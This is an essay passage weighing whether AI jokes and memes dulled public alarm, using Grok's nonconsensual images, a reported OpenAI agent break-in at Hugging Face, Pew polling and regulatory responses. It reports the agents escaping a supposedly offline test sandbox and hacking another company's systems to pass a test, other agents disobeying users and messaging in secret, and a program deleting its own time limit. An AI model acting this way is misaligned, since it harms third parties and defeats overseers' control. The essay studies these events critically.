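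Any effect of the earlier jokes might show in the months before the scandal, when people could still have prevented it. In August 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, signed a letter that warned of "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Experts told Reuters that the company ignored it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X had filed three annual reports with the European Union on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 such images from the Grok episode. Grok's clownish reputation may have made it seem too silly to assess. But X also had a commercial reason to leave its own product out of a report on risks, which would explain the omission even if the jokes had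 no effect.

The official response continued, but slowly. By October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. It had also been unable to investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters had found Grok still sexualising pictures of people when users explicitly said the subjects had not consented.

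On 2 December, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make sexualized images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. According to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, the EU acted after the outrage over Grok. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect.

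Vergnolle thinks Europe might have done better to enforce the law it already had. The European Commission's investigation of X was still running when she wrote in December, and she mentions intense pressure from the American government to go easy on platforms. That pressure and the gaps in British law both help to explain the delays, and the MechaHitler jokes probably add little to that explanation.

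### The break-in at Hugging Face

The January pictures alarmed people because of what users did with a compliant tool. The July break-in is a better test for anyone who worries about catastrophic risk, because the agents did something nobody had asked them to do.

OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could exploit security weaknesses. It had relaxed some of their safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that it was one of its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

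A public explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*, later summarised records of 1,206 agents that were involved in some way, roughly 700 of which took part in the attack. In three records, the model's text raised the question of warning people, but METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found no sign that any agent had tried to. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and in September OpenAI reported more cases of its agents disobeying their users.

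People had laughed at or shrugged off milder cases, such as the Sakana program that deleted its own time limit. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that competent escape attempts would be "an old story".

In July 2026 it was not an old story. A *Guardian* article reposted in SoylentNews' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents are a Wake-up Call to Risks* called the break-in "about as terrifying as it sounds". OpenAI and Hugging Face described it as unprecedented, according to The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in ‘Unprecedented’ Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing*. Willison had enjoyed Sydney's smileys in 2023 and collected Google's goofy answers in 2024, so he had seen as many of the jokes as anybody. He called the break-in "wild" and took it seriously, though his main worry was a practical one. He thought it made the strongest case yet that restrictions on who can use the best models are making software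 harder to defend. (Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack, because the safeguards on leading American ones got in the way.)

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their prediction was about a gradual series of attempts, each slightly better than the last, which the public gets used to one at a time. The break-in was a big jump from a program that deleted a time limit. A fairer test would compare press coverage of the first disclosure in July with coverage of later, similarly serious ones. If the fourth break-in got a tenth of the attention of the first, that would support their prediction, though the cause might be boredom rather than laughter.

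### Toddlers and teenagers

People did joke about the break-in. A CNET report, which SoylentNews reposted, said the models had "toddled over into the open internet", an image close to Gwern's small child who makes threats. But the report also described a "creepier part", which was that the agent hadn't been trying to be malicious. *The Hugging Face Incident* has a jokey web address but an earnest message. It remarks that human hackers who did the same would have committed several felonies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has a Really Dark Secret You Should Know About* opens with an Alexa speaker that conspires with the washing machine and the air conditioner to kill its owner. A review of about 11,000 words follows, which describes the break-in as the most important event of its kind in the history of AI. In all three pieces the humour draws readers into a serious account, which better fits the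 view that jokes can carry a warning than the view that they hide one.

Jimmy Kimmel, who had joked about Sydney in 2023, is a harder case. On 17 September 2026 he joked about reports that AI agents had uploaded files without permission and exchanged messages in secret. TheWrap's *Jimmy Kimmel Knows How to Convince Trump AI Is Dangerous* quotes him comparing them to teenagers who get together "to smoke cloves and listen to Frank Zappa". He said "We need to send AI to military school!" because it does dangerous things you tell it not to do and lies when you catch it.

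Kimmel's comparison of AI to a teenager could lead viewers to think that its disobedience is a phase and that it will grow up into a decent adult. Gwern thinks people have no grounds to trust that a machine will do so.

Yet most of the jokes in the monologue were about people who refuse to worry. President Trump had said that robots would not take over the world, and Kimmel said that this is what the president says at the start of the film in which they do. OK! Magazine's *Jimmy Kimmel Has an Idea* (2026) reports that the studio audience cheered when he proposed making Trump take the danger seriously by telling him that ChatGPT was about to release the government's files on Trump and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The joke only works if the danger is real and the president is foolish to deny it. The cheering is therefore hard to read as indifference to AI, though some of it was surely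 dislike of Trump.

### Mocking the people who warn

The harshest ridicule of the autumn was aimed at people who raised the alarm. In September, an Anthropic researcher left the company and warned that AI might destroy humanity. Others who had quit AI research gave similar warnings, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Wonkette (2026), a political humour site, called all this a moral panic about problems that "techbro dipshits" had "made up in their own heads". Its writer thought the researcher's announcement looked like "a breakdown", and compared the executives who agreed with Amodei to schoolgirls copying each other's hairstyles.

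The article doesn't mention the break-in at Hugging Face, a serious omission in a piece about whether AI agents could get out of control, but it doesn't mention glue on pizza either. It argues that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do because this raises share prices, and that they promise to regulate themselves to avoid outside regulation. Bender and Hanna make much the same case. The article also quotes the late Bill Wisher, who co-wrote *Terminator 2* and wondered why people assume that machines would kill the humans who made them.

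The writer is alarmed about AI, but for other reasons. The article blames the technology for its effects on the climate, human rights and people's sanity, and mocks Trump for ruling out regulation.

A few months before the break-in, the lifestyle site Man of Many came closer to inferring from silly errors that AI is safe. Its article described the reading list full of invented books and a travel company's AI that sent tourists to Tasmanian hot springs that don't exist. It concluded that AI's errors of this kind are "proof of its essential flaws", not signs of a great threat to come, and argued that AI could take over the planet only if it were good at what it does. So at least one writer has reasoned in the way Gwern fears. The July break-in badly weakened this argument, because the agents were very good at something dangerous while chatbots elsewhere were still making things up. The break-in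 doesn't affect the article's other, better argument, that people are already giving AI work it isn't ready for.

Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms suggests that ridicule keeps worried people quiet. If so, articles like Wonkette's, which called a 27-year-old's warning a breakdown, should discourage others from speaking up. Several researchers still spoke up that September, but this is weak evidence that ridicule had no effect, since anyone it silenced would not appear in the news.

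### What companies and the White House did

Stopping work costs an AI company money, so a pause is better evidence of alarm than a worried statement. Axios reported that OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after what the Associated Press described as agents probing government websites. The people who made these decisions had read the technical reports, and nothing suggests that a decade of chatbot jokes had made them complacent. They may also have feared lawsuits or another embarrassing headline.

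Two US government actions look like responses to the break-in but are harder to interpret. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. A day earlier, Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it committed the president to little.

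Two weeks before he signed it, Trump had called the idea that AI would take over the world "a HOAX", in a post that Wonkette quotes, and compared it to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his impeachments. This is the most powerful example of dismissal in the story, but the comparison comes from his own political quarrels and has no obvious connection to AI memes. Kimmel mentioned people in the administration who thought the warnings were an attempt to hurt Republicans in the midterm elections, a belief that could reassure them without any help from memes.

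### Public concern in the years of the memes

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

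The large rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT was new and Sydney was threatening its users. After that, concern stayed almost level while people laughed at Gemini's soldiers, the glue on the pizza and Grok's remarks about South Africa. One would expect concern to have fallen if the memes had been strongly calming, and to have kept rising if they had worked as warnings in the way Trifunović and colleagues hope. Perhaps they did neither, or perhaps some calmed people while others alarmed them. Concern might also have kept rising without the memes.

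Pew's question doesn't distinguish between kinds of concern, so someone who fears for their job and someone who fears extinction give the same answer. The last of these surveys also came before MechaHitler and well before the incidents of 2026, so the series can't show how the public reacted to them.

British polls from January 2026 cover Grok's pictures directly. YouGov found that 87% of people thought AI tools should not be allowed to make "undressed" images of real adults, according to Futurism. Ipsos' *Britons support banning phones in schools* reports public support for making it illegal to use AI to create intimate images of people without their consent, and for fining or banning social media companies that let users share them. Few Britons seem to have shared Musk's amusement, and only 12% had a positive view of X. But these are single polls about what the law should be, and a person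 can want such pictures banned without having any opinion on whether AI is getting out of hand.

Even people who share AI jokes for fun seem to have had mixed feelings. Bored Panda's 2026 collection *72 Funny And Relatable Memes For Anyone Who Loves Hating On AI* includes jokes about lost jobs, overpromised models and a surgeon who turns out to be ChatGPT. One caption reads "Regulating The Trivial While Ignoring The Existential". Alongside the jokes, the site reports a survey in which 69% of respondents said they trusted AI-generated content less than human work. As with the laxative gummy bears, people can laugh at a product and still distrust it.

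### Alarm compared with what?

In these two cases, years of jokes did not leave people unable to take a grave AI failure seriously. Governments blocked Grok and investigated X within days, and OpenAI stopped some of its own training. The jokes may still have made the response smaller or later, but we can't tell without knowing how people would have responded in 2026 if there had been no memes.

A survey taken after the break-in could not show on its own whether the jokes dulled alarm, because it would not measure how many readers would have become more worried without them. Suppose it found that 60% of the people who read about the break-in had become more worried about AI (an invented figure). If 80% would have become more worried without the jokes, the jokes dulled a good deal of alarm. If the figure would have been 60% anyway, they made no difference. If it would have been 40%, they had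 prepared people to take the news seriously.

The two incidents also differed from the failures people had joked about earlier, in ways that could explain the alarm on their own. Grok's pictures had identifiable victims, some of them children, and a French minister could call the pictures illegal without taking a view on how powerful AI is. The agents at Hugging Face showed a skill that the glue answer did not. Benign violation theory predicts that people will stop laughing when a violation stops being benign, whatever they laughed at before. If that explanation is right, the serious reaction in 2026 reflects how bad these incidents were and is very weak evidence about the effect of the earlier jokes.

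A loose comparison for Grok is the earlier programs that undressed women in photographs. They had existed for years on obscure websites and Telegram channels, where hardly anyone made popular jokes about them. Regulators in several countries acted together only when the same abuse reached X, accompanied by laughing emojis from the site's owner. If jokes had held regulators back, the earlier programs should have met the stronger response. Regulators probably responded more strongly to Grok because millions of people could see the abuse on X. The owner's jokes can only have made it more visible, whatever they did to anyone's sense of danger.

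Researchers could still usefully study whether memes dull alarm about the break-in, because many people have never heard of it. They could show one group a few dozen old memes about chatbots over several weeks, show a second group jokes about something else, and show a third group nothing. They could then tell all three groups about the agents and ask how worried they are. The second group would help them check whether any effect came simply from memes putting people in a good mood. The results would apply to the public, but less to an OpenAI engineer who had read the agents' records or a president who thought the whole subject was a trick by his opponents.
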